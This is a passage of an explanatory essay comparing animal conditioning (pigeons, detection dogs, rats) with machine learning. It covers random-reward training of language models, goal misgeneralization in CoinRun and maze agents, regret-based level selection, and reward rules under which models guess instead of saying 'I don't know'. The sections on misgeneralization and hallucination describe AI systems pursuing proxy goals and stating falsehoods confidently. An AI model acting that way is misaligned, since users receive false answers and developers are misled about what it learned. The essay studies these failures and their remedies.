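The starting score also matters. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that training should be credited with improving reasoning only if the trained model beats what the untrained model can do with a standard prompt. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scores below its ability when given its official prompt. When Shao and colleagues put meaningless placeholder Latin before each question, the untrained model's score on MATH-500 rose from 49.4 to 68.8 per cent, nearly as large a rise as training with random rewards produced. Wu and colleagues likewise found that much of the apparent gain from training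 only brought the model up to the level it had already reached without the chat format.

Chen and colleagues report that Oertell and others (2025) attributed the gains from random rewards to quirks of the training method and the tests, and found that such rewards sometimes made models worse. In Chen and colleagues' own experiments, one version of Llama improved from 65.6 to 76.6 per cent on MATH-500 within 100 steps of unclipped training, before the training became unstable and the score collapsed. They take the improvement as evidence against memorisation as the explanation. But this model had been trained on the outputs of a stronger one, and they report that both the stronger model and the original Llama showed signs of prior exposure to the test.

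*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the effect to particular layers of the network, where it reports that random rewards activate shortcuts to memorised answers. However, it assumes that every question the model got wrong before training and right afterwards had leaked into its training data, which is part of what the study set out to show.

The evidence published by early 2026 best supports the explanation that random rewards bring out answers and habits the model had already acquired. Shao and colleagues moved closer to this view in a February 2026 revision, writing that large gains from random rewards can arise without any real improvement in ability. It is still unclear why training moves the model in this direction. Clipping may contribute, but chance movements in a few runs could also produce gains.

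### Pigeons and programs

Skinner's account fits a simpler policy learner better than it fits GRPO, under which a reward that came every time would have no effect. If the simpler learner has a baseline of zero and receives a reward of 1 on every trial, whatever it does becomes more likely. These changes cancel on average, but chance can lead one learner to act nearly always and another almost never. Further updates are tiny at either extreme, so each learner may stay there for a long time, like two pigeons with different rituals.

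When Shao and colleagues trained Qwen with random rewards, repeated runs with clipping consistently improved. They trace much of that improvement to habits the model had before training. In this respect, the gains look less like rituals peculiar to one learner and more like the result of Staddon and Simmelhag, whose birds came to behave alike because they were all pigeons waiting for food.

However, the comparison with their birds fails in an important way, because pecking replaced the birds' most common behaviour, whereas random rewards made Qwen's most common way of answering even more common. Pigeons also peck food, while a reward of 1 has no connection with Python. Finally, the birds' pecking followed a cue, the time since the last feeding, and a coin toss provides no such cue.

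Free food and random rewards can both show how much of a change depends on the link between action and reward. The version of *Spurious Rewards* for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning recommends random rewards as a control in future studies. If a new reward raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 25 points, a developer could attribute only about four of those points to the reward's information about the answers, because random rewards had already produced a gain of 21.

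## When the place decides whether an animal responds to the cue

Explosives-detection dogs spend much of their working time searching places that contain no explosives. A dog that has often earned food or a toy for finding TNT may still walk past a hidden charge in a building where it has never found one. The odour is the cue and the building is the context. The dog has learned that the odour leads to a reward, but it has also learned that searches in this building turn up nothing, and this keeps it from responding to the odour there.

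### A path that never paid

*The role of context specificity in learning* (Gazit, Goldblatt and Terkel, 2005) reports four experiments with seven highly trained dogs. In the first, the dogs alternated between path A, which always had five hidden explosives, and path B, which was very similar but never had any. Within a few sessions they searched less on path B, often walking slowly instead of trotting or running, but still searched as hard as ever on path A.

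The researchers then used only path B and hid one explosive there every fourth day. The dogs were less likely to detect an explosive than in the first experiment. To test whether such rare targets would discourage the dogs anywhere, the researchers tried the same schedule on a new path, C, which also closely resembled the others. The dogs searched more eagerly on path C and were more likely to find the explosive, so rarity alone could not explain their poor performance on path B.

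Finally, the researchers tried to restore the dogs' motivation to search path B with 12 daily sessions there, each with one hidden explosive. The dogs did not regain their normal motivation, even though one explosive every fourth day had been enough to keep them searching on path C.

### Dogs that remember the odour but stop searching

A dog may miss an explosive because it has forgotten the odour or because it never got close enough to smell it. Porritt, Shapiro and colleagues (2015), in *Performance decline by search dogs in repetitive tasks, and mitigation strategies*, trained 21 dogs to find three explosives and one harmless substance, then moved them to a new place to work for about six weeks. Angle and Waggoner, in *Vigilance of Detector Dogs in Repetitive Searches*, describe the setting as a closed elementary school, where each dog searched four rooms once or twice every weekday. Seven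 dogs found explosives there, seven found only the harmless substance and seven found nothing they had learned to detect.

The dogs that found nothing became less thorough after just three searches. When the researchers later hid all four substances in the school, this group detected only 23 per cent of them. But on two training days held elsewhere during the working period, all three groups did equally well, which shows that the dogs still knew the odours.

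In *A laboratory model of canine search vigilance decrement, I*, Aviles-Rosa, DeChant and colleagues (2023) measured searching and recognition separately. They taught 18 mixed-breed dogs from shelters to sniff three ports in a panel and to alert by holding their nose for four seconds in any port that smelled of smokeless powder. A correct alert earned a treat, but correctly finding all three ports clear earned nothing, as is usual in detection training. The dogs worked in two almost identical rooms, and at first 36 of the 40 trials in each session included the powder. The researchers then cut this to four trials in one room for five days.

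| | Room with the target on 90% of trials | Room with the target on 10% of trials |
|---|---|---|
| Correct trials | 93% | 33% |
| Trials that ran out of time before a full search or an alert | 3% | 53% |
| Time before the first sniff | 8 seconds | 26 seconds |
| Alerts once the dog had sniffed the port with the target | 98% | 98% |

The bottom row shows that the dogs responded to the odour as reliably as before whenever they smelled it. They may have been readier to alert on the trials when they chose to search, so the figure could be slightly too high. Aviles-Rosa and colleagues explain the pattern by treating detection as a chain of two behaviours. The handler's command, or the place itself, starts the search, and the odour then prompts the alert. When targets are rare, most searches earn no treat, so searching weakens, but alerting persists because it still earns a treat every time the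 dog responds to the odour.

The dogs' reluctance was reasonable given their rewards. A full search in the second room had a one-in-ten chance of earning a treat, so a dog lost little by ignoring the command. A security service cares about the explosives a dog might miss, but the dog experiences no consequences for missing them.

### Why some dogs recovered and others did not

When Aviles-Rosa and colleagues returned the target to 90 per cent of trials, every dog recovered in the first session. Porritt's dogs needed six searches with explosives present to catch up with the other groups, and Gazit's dogs had not fully recovered after 12 sessions.

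Aviles-Rosa and colleagues attribute the difference from Gazit's result to the rate of targets, because one explosive every four sessions was probably too few to revive searching. But Gazit used that schedule in the second experiment. The attempt at retraining used one explosive in every session, fewer than the five on path A but more than was needed on path C.

A dog's reluctance to search can also sustain itself, because a dog that does not search cannot discover that conditions have improved. In the laboratory, a dog that still searched on half the trials would have earned about 18 treats in its first session back at 90 per cent. A dog that detected 23 per cent of targets, like those in the school, would find about three explosives in 12 sessions with one target each. The laboratory dogs had also found many targets in the room before targets became rare, whereas the dogs on path B had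 no such history there.

### Remedies

Planting real explosives at a work site keeps dogs searching, but it can be dangerous or impractical. Porritt and colleagues avoided this problem by using a harmless substance instead. This risked teaching the dogs to search only for that substance, but when explosives appeared in the school, the dogs that had found only the harmless substance detected them just as well as the dogs that had been finding explosives all along. *Maintaining performance in searching dogs* (Thrailkill, Porritt and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar benefit in rats that learned to detect a second, irrelevant stimulus.

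*Calibrating canines* (2024) proposes a single harmless odour that handlers of many kinds of detection dog could plant where they work. The odour is rare in the environment, so dogs should seldom come across it by accident. But some venues do not allow any planted targets, and a strange package in a crowded place can alarm the public.

DeChant, Aviles Rosa and colleagues (2023), in *A laboratory model of canine search vigilance decrement, II*, tried two remedies that need no planted target, using the same 18 dogs. In one experiment, nine of the dogs received food after about two thirds of the trials in the low-target room, whatever they had done. These dogs ran out of time on 23 per cent of trials, compared with 49 per cent for the other nine, but gave false alerts on 26 per cent, compared with 8 per cent. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the dogs found hardly any more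 targets. False alerts were most common in the first three dogs, which got the food as soon as a trial ended, so it may have rewarded whatever they had just done. Delaying the food by five seconds made false alerts less common in later dogs but did not eliminate them.

In the other experiment, the researchers paired a tone with food, then played it during searches to try to make the dogs keener. But the dogs ran out of time slightly more often when the tone was on, perhaps because they turned towards the loudspeaker.

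Gradually making targets rarer during training worked better. In *Increasing odor detection performance after training with progressively leaner schedules* (DeChant, Aviles-Rosa and colleagues, 2023), nine dogs practised in the high-target room while the researchers reduced the share of trials with a target from 80 to 20 per cent, in steps of ten percentage points. A dog moved to the next step only after two sessions with at least 85 per cent of trials correct. The other nine dogs continued to train with targets in 90 per cent of trials. The researchers then tested all the dogs in the other room, with targets in 10 per cent of trials. They later repeated the comparison in 23 working explosives dogs, with only three days of training and tests at 10, 5 and 0 per cent.

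| Remedy | Correct trials with the remedy | Correct trials without it |
|---|---|---|
| Free food | 51% | 43% |
| Tone previously paired with food | 50% | 47% |
| Practice with increasingly rare targets, laboratory dogs | 91% | 60% |
| Practice with increasingly rare targets, working dogs | 92% | 82% |

Only the two differences for practice with rare targets were statistically significant. One laboratory dog, which the figures leave out, stopped performing in both rooms after this training, so the method does not suit every animal. The laboratory dogs that received the training were the same ones that had received free food and the tone in the earlier experiments, which might have helped them. The experiment with working dogs makes this less likely to be the whole explanation, because the researchers assigned those dogs to groups at random.

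Practice with rare targets probably helps because it gets dogs used to long runs of trials without a target. A dog trained with 36 targets in 40 trials never meets more than four empty trials in a row within a session. The test has four targets and 36 empty trials, so at least one empty stretch must last eight trials or longer. To a dog that has known only sessions with many targets, such a stretch is a sign that the rewards have stopped. A dog that has worked through sessions with eight targets has often received a treat after a long empty stretch.

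Even the untreated laboratory dogs improved with experience of rare targets, from 43 per cent correct to 47 and then 60 over the three experiments in the table. Few dogs get such experience in ordinary training. In an earlier survey of 38 professional handlers, which DeChant and colleagues cite, three quarters ran at most one search without a target per training session, and 13 per cent never ran any. But practice with rare targets can only slow the decline. A dog that never finds anything will eventually stop searching, so DeChant and colleagues suggest also planting a harmless odour for dogs to find.

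### Renewal

**Extinction** is the decline of a behaviour that no longer earns reward. If the animal then goes somewhere else, the behaviour often returns, which is called **renewal**. This can happen when the animal goes back to the place where it first earned rewards, or when it enters a new one, as Gazit's dogs did on path C. Renewal shows that extinction leaves much of the original learning intact.

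Therapists sometimes try to reduce drug-seeking by repeatedly exposing people to things they associate with a drug, without giving them the drug. Fraser and Janak (2019), in *Occasion setters attain incentive motivational value*, report that this rarely has lasting effects. This may be because the treatment doesn't account for how much a cue's effect depends on the situation. For example, someone who no longer reacts to a syringe in a clinic may still react to one at home.

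The Rescorla–Wagner rule can produce renewal. Suppose a search command starts with a strength of 1 from earlier training, the two paths start at zero, and all three are equally salient. Searching always pays on path A and never on path B. Each trial changes the command and the path by the same amount, so the total change in the command must equal the changes in the two paths added together. If the command settles at *S*, path A must settle at 1 − *S* and path B at −*S*. Therefore

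*S* − 1 = (1 − *S*) + (−*S*), which gives *S* = 2/3

| Place | Strength of the place | Strength of the command | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path A | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Path B | −2/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| A new path | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Path B ends up with a negative strength, which cancels the command's effect only on that path. The command keeps most of its own strength, so the animal searches again on a new path.

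### Why extinction stays local

What Gazit's dogs had learned from rewards carried over to path C, but what they had learned from the lack of rewards on path B did not. Gazit and colleagues conclude that once an animal has learned a behaviour well enough to perform it anywhere, extinguishing it in one place will not extinguish it elsewhere. Trainers who want to eliminate such a behaviour may have to do so in every place where it matters.

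The number of places probably accounts for part of this asymmetry. If searching pays in *R* places and fails in *U* places, the same calculation gives the command a strength in any new place of

*S* = (1 + *R*) / (1 + *R* + *U*)

With ten rewarded places and one unrewarded place, this is 11/12, so the dog should search almost normally on a new path. With one rewarded place and ten unrewarded ones, it is 2/12, and the dog should hardly search there. On this account, extinction stays local when the animal has met it in few places and reward in many, as experienced detection dogs have.

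Rewarded learning does not always transfer to new places, either. Gazit and colleagues note that animals trained in one place usually respond less reliably to the same cue in another. Aviles-Rosa's dogs, which had learned their task in a single room, took five to eight sessions to reach the required standard in the almost identical room next door. A fairer test of the asymmetry between reward and extinction would reward an animal in one place, extinguish the behaviour in a second for the same length of time, and then observe the animal in a third.

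The rule explains less well why retraining the dogs on path B failed. Under the rule, rewards should reduce a negative strength as readily as they build a positive one, although dogs that seldom found the explosive would have had few rewards to learn from. The rule also cannot explain how some contexts, described earlier, affect responding without producing any measurable expectation of their own.

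### Contexts that change what a cue means

A context can affect behaviour in two ways. It may trigger the behaviour directly, as when a pigeon pecks whenever it is in a particular box. Or it may signal whether a cue will lead to reward, while prompting little or no behaviour on its own. Psychologists call the second role **occasion setting**, and a stimulus that plays it an occasion setter. A system prompt can play a similar role for a language model.

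The four probe tests cannot always distinguish these roles. Suppose a place and a tone each have a strength of 0.5, and the animal responds only when the total reaches 0.8. It will respond to the tone in that place but not to either alone, as it would if the place were an occasion setter. Extinguishing the place alone can distinguish the two. If strengths add, extinction reduces the place's strength to zero and the total to 0.5, so the animal stops responding to the tone there. If the place is an occasion setter, the tone should keep its effect.

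Places are hard to study in this way because they last a long time and have many features. Fraser and Janak used a brief visual signal instead. They gave 40 rats food after a sound only if the signal had come first, with a five-second gap between the two. Each session also included the signal alone and the sound alone, both without food. These rats learned to put their heads in the food port during the sound mainly when the signal had come first. Ten other rats, which received food at random, did not learn this pattern.

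The researchers then gave 20 of the trained rats four sessions of the signal alone, without food. The rats stopped approaching the port when the signal appeared alone, but the signal still increased their response to the sound. They responded less overall than before, probably because they had also gone through a test without food, but they distinguished the sound with the signal from the sound alone just as well. This is good evidence that the signal did not simply add its own strength to the sound's. The evidence would be stronger if the signal had ever led directly to food, because the rats had already learned in training that the signal alone brought none.

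Detection dogs appear to use places mostly to interpret the command to search. In the low-target room, searching on command was unlikely to earn a reward, although the odour of smokeless powder meant the same as before. The dog experiments do not show whether the place lowered the dogs' general expectation of reward or changed only the meaning of the command. A trainer could test this on path B by asking for a different trick, one that had always earned the same toy. If the dogs performed it eagerly, the path would have changed only what the search command meant.

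### Rats that work for the signal

Fraser and Janak also tested whether the signal had become attractive in itself. They let 20 of the trained rats make a new response that produced the signal, the sound or both, but never food. The rats worked more for the signal than for the sound, and about as much for the signal as for both together. Rats that had received food at random showed no such preference, so the signal was not simply more interesting to look at.

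This result is surprising because the sound came closer to the food. If the signal had got its value from the sound, the sound should also have been worth working for, but it was not. The signal still attracted the 20 rats that had been through the signal-only sessions, more than two weeks after their last food reward. When rats earned the signal without the sound, they seldom checked the food port, so they evidently wanted the signal without taking it to mean that food had arrived.

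A place where a cue leads to reward may therefore guide an animal's response to that cue, and may also attract the animal and make it keener to seek rewards before the cue appears. Fraser and Janak suggest that this could contribute to relapse into drug use, although a signal lasting seconds may not work quite as a street or a room does.

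## Game-playing agents that learn the location instead of the object

Gazit's dogs had some reason to treat two similar paths differently, because only one had always held explosives. In the video game CoinRun, the rewarded object is a coin that is always at the far right of the level, so a program learning to play cannot find out whether the location matters. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019) introduced the game in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* to measure how well such programs, known as agents, handle levels they have not played. A character starts at the far left of each level and has to get past obstacles and monsters to reach the coin. Touching the coin earns the only reward and ends the level. The level also ends if the character dies or 1,000 time steps pass.

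The reward is correct, since running to the right earns nothing by itself. But the schedule confounds the cue (the coin) with part of the context (the right-hand end of the level), so an agent that runs to the end of every level earns as much as one that looks for the coin.

The game can generate practically unlimited levels, and Cobbe and colleagues found that agents needed thousands of them. Even after training on 16,000 levels, agents did noticeably worse on new ones. This variety teaches an agent to jump and dodge in unfamiliar surroundings, but it does not separate the coin from the end of the level, just as extra sessions with a constant tone cannot separate the tone from the box.

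### Moving the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, always with the coin against the right-hand wall. They then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agents still avoided obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

This kind of failure is called **goal misgeneralization**. The agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what earned it rewards in training. Langosco and colleagues separately counted agents that died or got stuck, because those agents had failed in a different way.

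A level with a moved coin provides both kinds of contrast case, because the agent can reach the end without finding a reward and can earn a reward far from the end. When the researchers moved the coin in just 2 per cent of the training levels, agents became much less likely to run past it in the test. Moving it more often reduced this behaviour further.

It is surprising that moving the coin in only 2 per cent of levels had such a large effect, because an agent loses little reward by ignoring the coin. An agent running to the right touches many of the moved coins by accident, and in a later version of this test it collected more than half of them. At that rate, it would lose less than 1 per cent of its reward by ignoring the coin.

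The agents had two parts, a policy that chose actions and a value estimate that helped to train the policy. The value estimate was much higher near the end of a level, and showing or hiding the coin made no discernible difference to it. Langosco and colleagues then let agents pass through the end wall. The value estimate peaked just before the wall, where the coin had been in training, but the agents kept going in all 114 cases. The policy had apparently learned to move right, while the value estimate had learned to favour the wall, so the two parts had picked up different features of the context from the same rewards.

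### Cheese, lines and keys

The same researchers trained agents to find cheese in mazes, always placing it in the upper right corner. When the researchers moved the cheese, the agents ignored it and went to the corner. The researchers also tried placing the cheese at random within a region around the corner during training. Agents did better as the region grew, but they continued to rely on location until the region was quite large.

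Agents trained in this way may learn about both the cheese and the corner. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) studied an agent trained with the cheese always in the five-by-five region at the top right. In some mazes the agent ignored the cheese and went to the corner, but in others it went to the cheese. A pigeon that pecks in response to both the tone and the box has a similarly mixed rule.

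Two features of an object can also be confounded. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a randomly placed yellow diagonal line, then gave them a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agents went to the gem in 89 per cent of 102 tests, which excluded mazes where the red line blocked the way to the gem. This was the wrong choice if the designer wanted lines, but nothing in training had indicated whether colour or shape mattered.

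In another game, agents earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, agents routinely went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half the keys were useless. Some even tried to reach the pictures of collected keys displayed in a corner of the screen. The agents had never been in a situation where collecting more keys was a waste of time, even though collecting a key was never perfectly confounded with opening a chest.

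### How much variation is enough

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment with a different training algorithm and ten training runs for each condition. Agents trained with the coin at the end of each level again ran past it when it was elsewhere. But agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20 per cent of each level learned to collect it wherever it appeared, even in parts of the level where they had never seen one.

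In this training, the researchers placed the coin at 80, 90 or 100 per cent of the level's length, so it was not at the very end in about two thirds of levels. In the experiment by Langosco and colleagues, 2 per cent of coins moved, but they could be anywhere. Each kind of variation helped in CoinRun.

How much an object's location must vary in training before an agent learns to seek the object depends on the game and the learner. In Shah and colleagues' training, an agent could have earned full reward by running to the last fifth of the level and only then looking for the coin. Their agents generalised more widely than the rewards required, much as pigeons trained with a tone and silence became sensitive to pitch. The maze agents generalised less widely, relying on the corner even after the cheese had begun to move. A developer therefore has to test the trained agent with the object in places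 that training did not cover.

Knowing what to vary is harder. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that earned rewards for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, often with a partner that already knew the order. The agent learned to follow its partner. When the researchers gave it a partner that always chose wrongly, it kept following and collected penalties, even though it could observe the penalties. Nobody had designed this game to mislead the agent. Its training had varied the obstacles and sometimes removed the partner, but whenever the partner was present, it had been right.

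The length of training games can also affect what an agent learns. In a grid game with apples, monsters and protective shields, agents trained for 25 steps at a time almost always had monsters around them, and learned to collect shields. In 200-step games, they kept collecting shields after destroying the monsters, when they should have switched to apples. Agents trained for 100 steps at a time did not make this mistake.

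Reading an agent's policy can sometimes reveal a problem before a test does. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent whose policy is a decision tree, a set of if-then rules that people can read. The agent trained in a small grid with a fixed goal, and its rules showed that it had learned a route that worked in that grid without learning to seek the goal. The networks that play CoinRun are much harder to read.

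### Why 59 per cent was close to failure

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried to solve the problem in *CoinRun* without giving any rewards in levels with moved coins. After ordinary training, the agent explored 50 such levels and saved images from the first 50 time steps of each. A proprietary algorithm called ACE then produced two candidate rules for what earned reward. Both fitted the original training, but one rewarded reaching the right-hand end and the other rewarded reaching the coin.

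One version of the agent pursued the average of the two candidates. For another version, a person could choose the right candidate by comparing two images, one typical of each. The agent then trained for 100,000 time steps using that candidate in place of real rewards. The researchers tested each agent on 50,000 new levels.

| Agent | Moved coins collected |
|---|---|
| Random rightward movements and jumps | 55.50% |
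| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, pursuing both candidates | 65.42% |
| ACE, pursuing the candidate a person chose | 71.70% |

The standard agent beat random rightward movement (top row) by only 3.63 percentage points, so its score is little evidence that it had mostly learned to collect coins. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that it did slightly better because it avoided monsters and got stuck less. In one level it kept jumping against the end wall with the coin visible behind it. The ACE agent turned back for the coin in the same situation.

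A better comparison keeps the agent's skill the same and removes only the coin. Shah and colleagues did this by making the coin invisible, and their standard agent earned almost the same reward as when the coin was visible. Langosco and colleagues also used an invisible coin, but their agents missed the coin slightly less often when it was visible, so it may have weakly influenced their behaviour.

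The 71.70 per cent is also hard to judge without an upper limit. Armstrong and colleagues did not train an agent with real rewards for moved coins, so any agent trained this way may have been unable to reach some of the coins that ACE missed. The method also needed unrewarded levels with moved coins, so someone still had to think of moving the coin.

### Which feature takes over

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that training may produce a skilled agent that pursues the wrong goal when two goals call for the same best actions in every training situation but very different actions elsewhere. The proof assumes that training can produce any capable agent that does as well as possible in the training situations, so it shows that this failure is possible, not that it is likely.

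In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to predict which feature an agent will learn. They trained agents to reach an object with a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross, and then trained some of them on a second object. They tested 108 agents with 276 pairs of objects, most of which the agents had never seen, and recorded which object each agent reached first. The choices were fairly consistent, and a single score for each object correctly predicted an agent's more frequent choice in about 90 per cent of the pairs they had held back.

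Shape generally influenced these choices more than colour did, unlike in the test with the yellow gem, so a preference for one kind of feature evidently does not carry over to every set of objects. Features from an agent's earlier training still had some influence after it had trained on a different object. When the two training objects shared a feature, agents learned less about the new feature, which resembles blocking in animals.

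Brown and Young explain these effects with a model inspired by the Rescorla–Wagner rule. An object's colour and shape replace the tone and the box. In a simplified version, suppose the rewarded object's total value rises to 1, shape is three times as salient as colour, and the agent trains on a black cross and then a red cross.

| | Cross | Black | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on the black cross | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
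| After further training on the red cross | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| If trained only on the red cross | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |

When training on the red cross begins, the cross shape already supplies 0.75 of the total, so red receives only a quarter of the remaining 0.25. This agent would prefer a new black object to a red one, even though its most recent rewards came from a red object.

The full model used the same 57 numbers for all 298 agents. When it was fitted only to agents with one stage of training, it also predicted the choices of agents with two. But a version that ignored the order of training did almost as well, so order accounted for little of the overall variation. The researchers used one type of network and one training algorithm, only in mazes, and ran each agent's training once.

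### Choosing levels by regret

A designer who doesn't know which feature an agent will learn could use a program to search for levels where the agent does badly. The natural measure is **regret**, the reward the best possible policy would earn in a level minus the reward the agent earns there. If the agent runs to the corner while the cheese is elsewhere, regret is high. If the maze has no route to the cheese, regret is zero, because no policy could do better. A search for levels with the lowest reward would keep choosing these impossible mazes.

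Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, tested this approach in three grid games. The methods they used keep a store of levels and repeat the following steps:

1. Generate new levels in the usual way and estimate the agent's regret on each.
2. Keep the levels with the highest regret and discard others.
3. Train the agent on levels from the store, then update their estimated regret.

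This can make rare levels common. Suppose the program generates 10,000 mazes, 100 of which have cheese away from the corner, and stores the 400 with the highest regret. An agent that always goes to the corner has almost no regret on the other 9,900 mazes. If it has high regret on all 100 exceptions, they all enter the store without the designer having to identify the corner as the problem. They then make up a quarter of the store, although they were only 1 per cent of the original mazes. As the agent learns to go to the cheese, its regret on these mazes falls and other levels can replace them.

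Abdel Sadek and colleagues also proved two results that explain why this should work. Training rarely finds the best policy, so they allow it to stop at any policy within a small tolerance of the best, with rewards scaled from 0 to 1. Suppose the tolerance is 0.02. If the cheese is away from the corner in 1 per cent of levels, a policy that ignores it loses at most 0.01 on average, so ordinary training could stop there. If the cheese is later elsewhere in 90 per cent of levels, and the policy loses at least 0.8 in each of them, its average loss is at least 0.72.

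Minimax regret training instead looks for the policy with the lowest worst-case average regret over any mix of levels. A perfect policy has no regret in any level, so the lowest possible value is zero. A policy within 0.02 of this value therefore has an average regret of at most 0.02 on any later mix of levels. This guarantee covers only levels that the search can produce, and it assumes that the agent can see everything relevant about the level and that the search always finds the mix with the highest regret. If the search finds a mix with less regret, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the shortfall.

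### Results and limits

In practice, ordinary training needed the following shares of levels that separated the intended goal from the alternative.

| Game | Alternative that usually earns the same reward | Share needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | going to the corner | about 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | going to the dish | about 1% |
| Keys and chests | collecting as many keys as possible | about 10% |

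In the corner game, every regret-based method that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried succeeded with a share of 1 per cent. The most advanced method also stored edited copies of levels it had trained on. With exact regret values, it was robust in all three games at every non-zero share they tested, down to one level in 100,000. With no such levels, it succeeded only if its edits could create them, for example by moving the cheese. In that case, the designer had supplied the missing variation through the editing rule.

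These games were simple enough for a program to calculate the best possible result, and therefore the exact regret. More realistic methods estimate regret by subtracting the agent's recent average reward from the highest reward it has ever earned in that level. If the agent has never done well there, the estimate can be close to zero even when the true regret is high. In the keys game, the most advanced method did worse than ordinary training when it used these estimates, probably because the agent rarely earned a high reward by chance in levels with few chests.

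The regret methods took about twice as long to run as ordinary training because they also had to evaluate levels by playing them. When the researchers moved the cheese around a single maze, agents trained with these methods still failed to reach it in certain positions, even if they did well overall.

Later work has concentrated on finding useful levels. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (January 2026) reports that methods relying on randomly generated levels fail in larger environments, and that training a program to generate levels performs significantly better there. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) favours levels with a high *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the agent's success rate, instead of estimating regret. This score is highest when the agent succeeds half the time.

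That score could help with levels where the coin has been moved and the agent sometimes touches it by accident. But if the agent always runs past the coin, its success rate on that level is zero, and so is the level's score. Such a level might never enter training, even though it would be among the most useful for teaching the agent to look for the coin. Abdel Sadek and colleagues noted in 2025 that nobody had tested this kind of scoring against goal misgeneralization.

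Regret-based training can also stall when some regret is unavoidable, as when an agent cannot see all the information it needs. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, showed that the search may keep choosing levels where the agent cannot improve and neglect others where it could. They proposed a refinement that lets learning continue on the neglected levels.

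All these methods depend on correct rewards in the rare levels they select. A designer who has hardly thought about levels with cheese outside the corner may have written a reward rule that is wrong for those levels. Selecting them more often would then train the agent on the mistake.

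## Reward rules that pay for answering or searching when it is not called for

The agents in CoinRun could see the coin even when they ran past it. Some behaviours of language models should instead depend on a cue that is not in the input, which is whether the model is likely to answer a question correctly. If it is unlikely to, it should abstain, for example by replying "I don't know", or look the answer up with a search tool. Developers often reward only a correct final answer, which makes guessing better than abstaining on every question and does not discourage unnecessary searches.

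### When answering pays

Suppose that a correct answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs λ (a penalty, unrelated to the λ in the Rescorla–Wagner rule). If the model's answer has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns on average

*p* − λ(1 − *p*)

Answering therefore beats abstaining when

*p* > λ/(1 + λ)

| Penalty for a wrong answer (λ) | Answering pays above | Average score at *p* = 0.1 | At *p* = 0.6 | At *p* = 0.9 |
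|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −2.6 | −0.6 | 0.6 |

If wrong answers carry no penalty, even a guess with a one-in-a-hundred chance of being right has a higher expected reward than "I don't know", so the reward rule encourages guessing on every question.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models still state falsehoods confidently, despite developers' attempts to train them not to, because tests reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. They asked one model for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. They also examined ten widely used tests of language models. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave at most partial credit. A developer who trains or selects models to do well on such tests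 will favour models that guess. Kalai and colleagues trace the origin of false answers to an earlier stage of training, when models learn to imitate text.

They propose that test questions state a confidence threshold *t* and a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) for wrong answers. This is the same rule, solved for the penalty. If the instructions omit the penalty, a model cannot determine whether a 60 per cent chance of being right is high enough to justify answering, and no single level of caution suits every penalty.

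### Rewarding models for abstaining

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared two reward rules using GRPO, the training method from the experiments with random rewards. Both rules gave 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, but the binary rule gave −1 for abstaining and the ternary rule gave 0. Under the binary rule, a guess therefore never scores worse than abstaining, and it scores better when it is right. The table shows average results on four sets of factual questions, which the models answered without search results.

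| Model and training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B, before training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Llama3.1-8B, binary rule | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Llama3.1-8B, ternary rule | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, binary rule | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ternary rule | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

Llama's rate of correct answers was 5.7 percentage points lower under the ternary rule than under the binary rule, and its rate of wrong answers was 42.8 points lower. About 88 per cent of the answers it no longer gave were therefore wrong. If it had abstained at random, that figure would have been about 63 per cent, so its abstentions depended, imperfectly, on whether it would have answered correctly. This experiment and the other training experiments below used small models from 2024, so their results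 are a better guide to the direction of an effect than to its size in current models.

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. If abstaining earns *a*, answering has the higher expected reward when *p*, the probability of being correct, is above (1 + *a*)/2. They tested Llama on one set of questions, this time with search results.

| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
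|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

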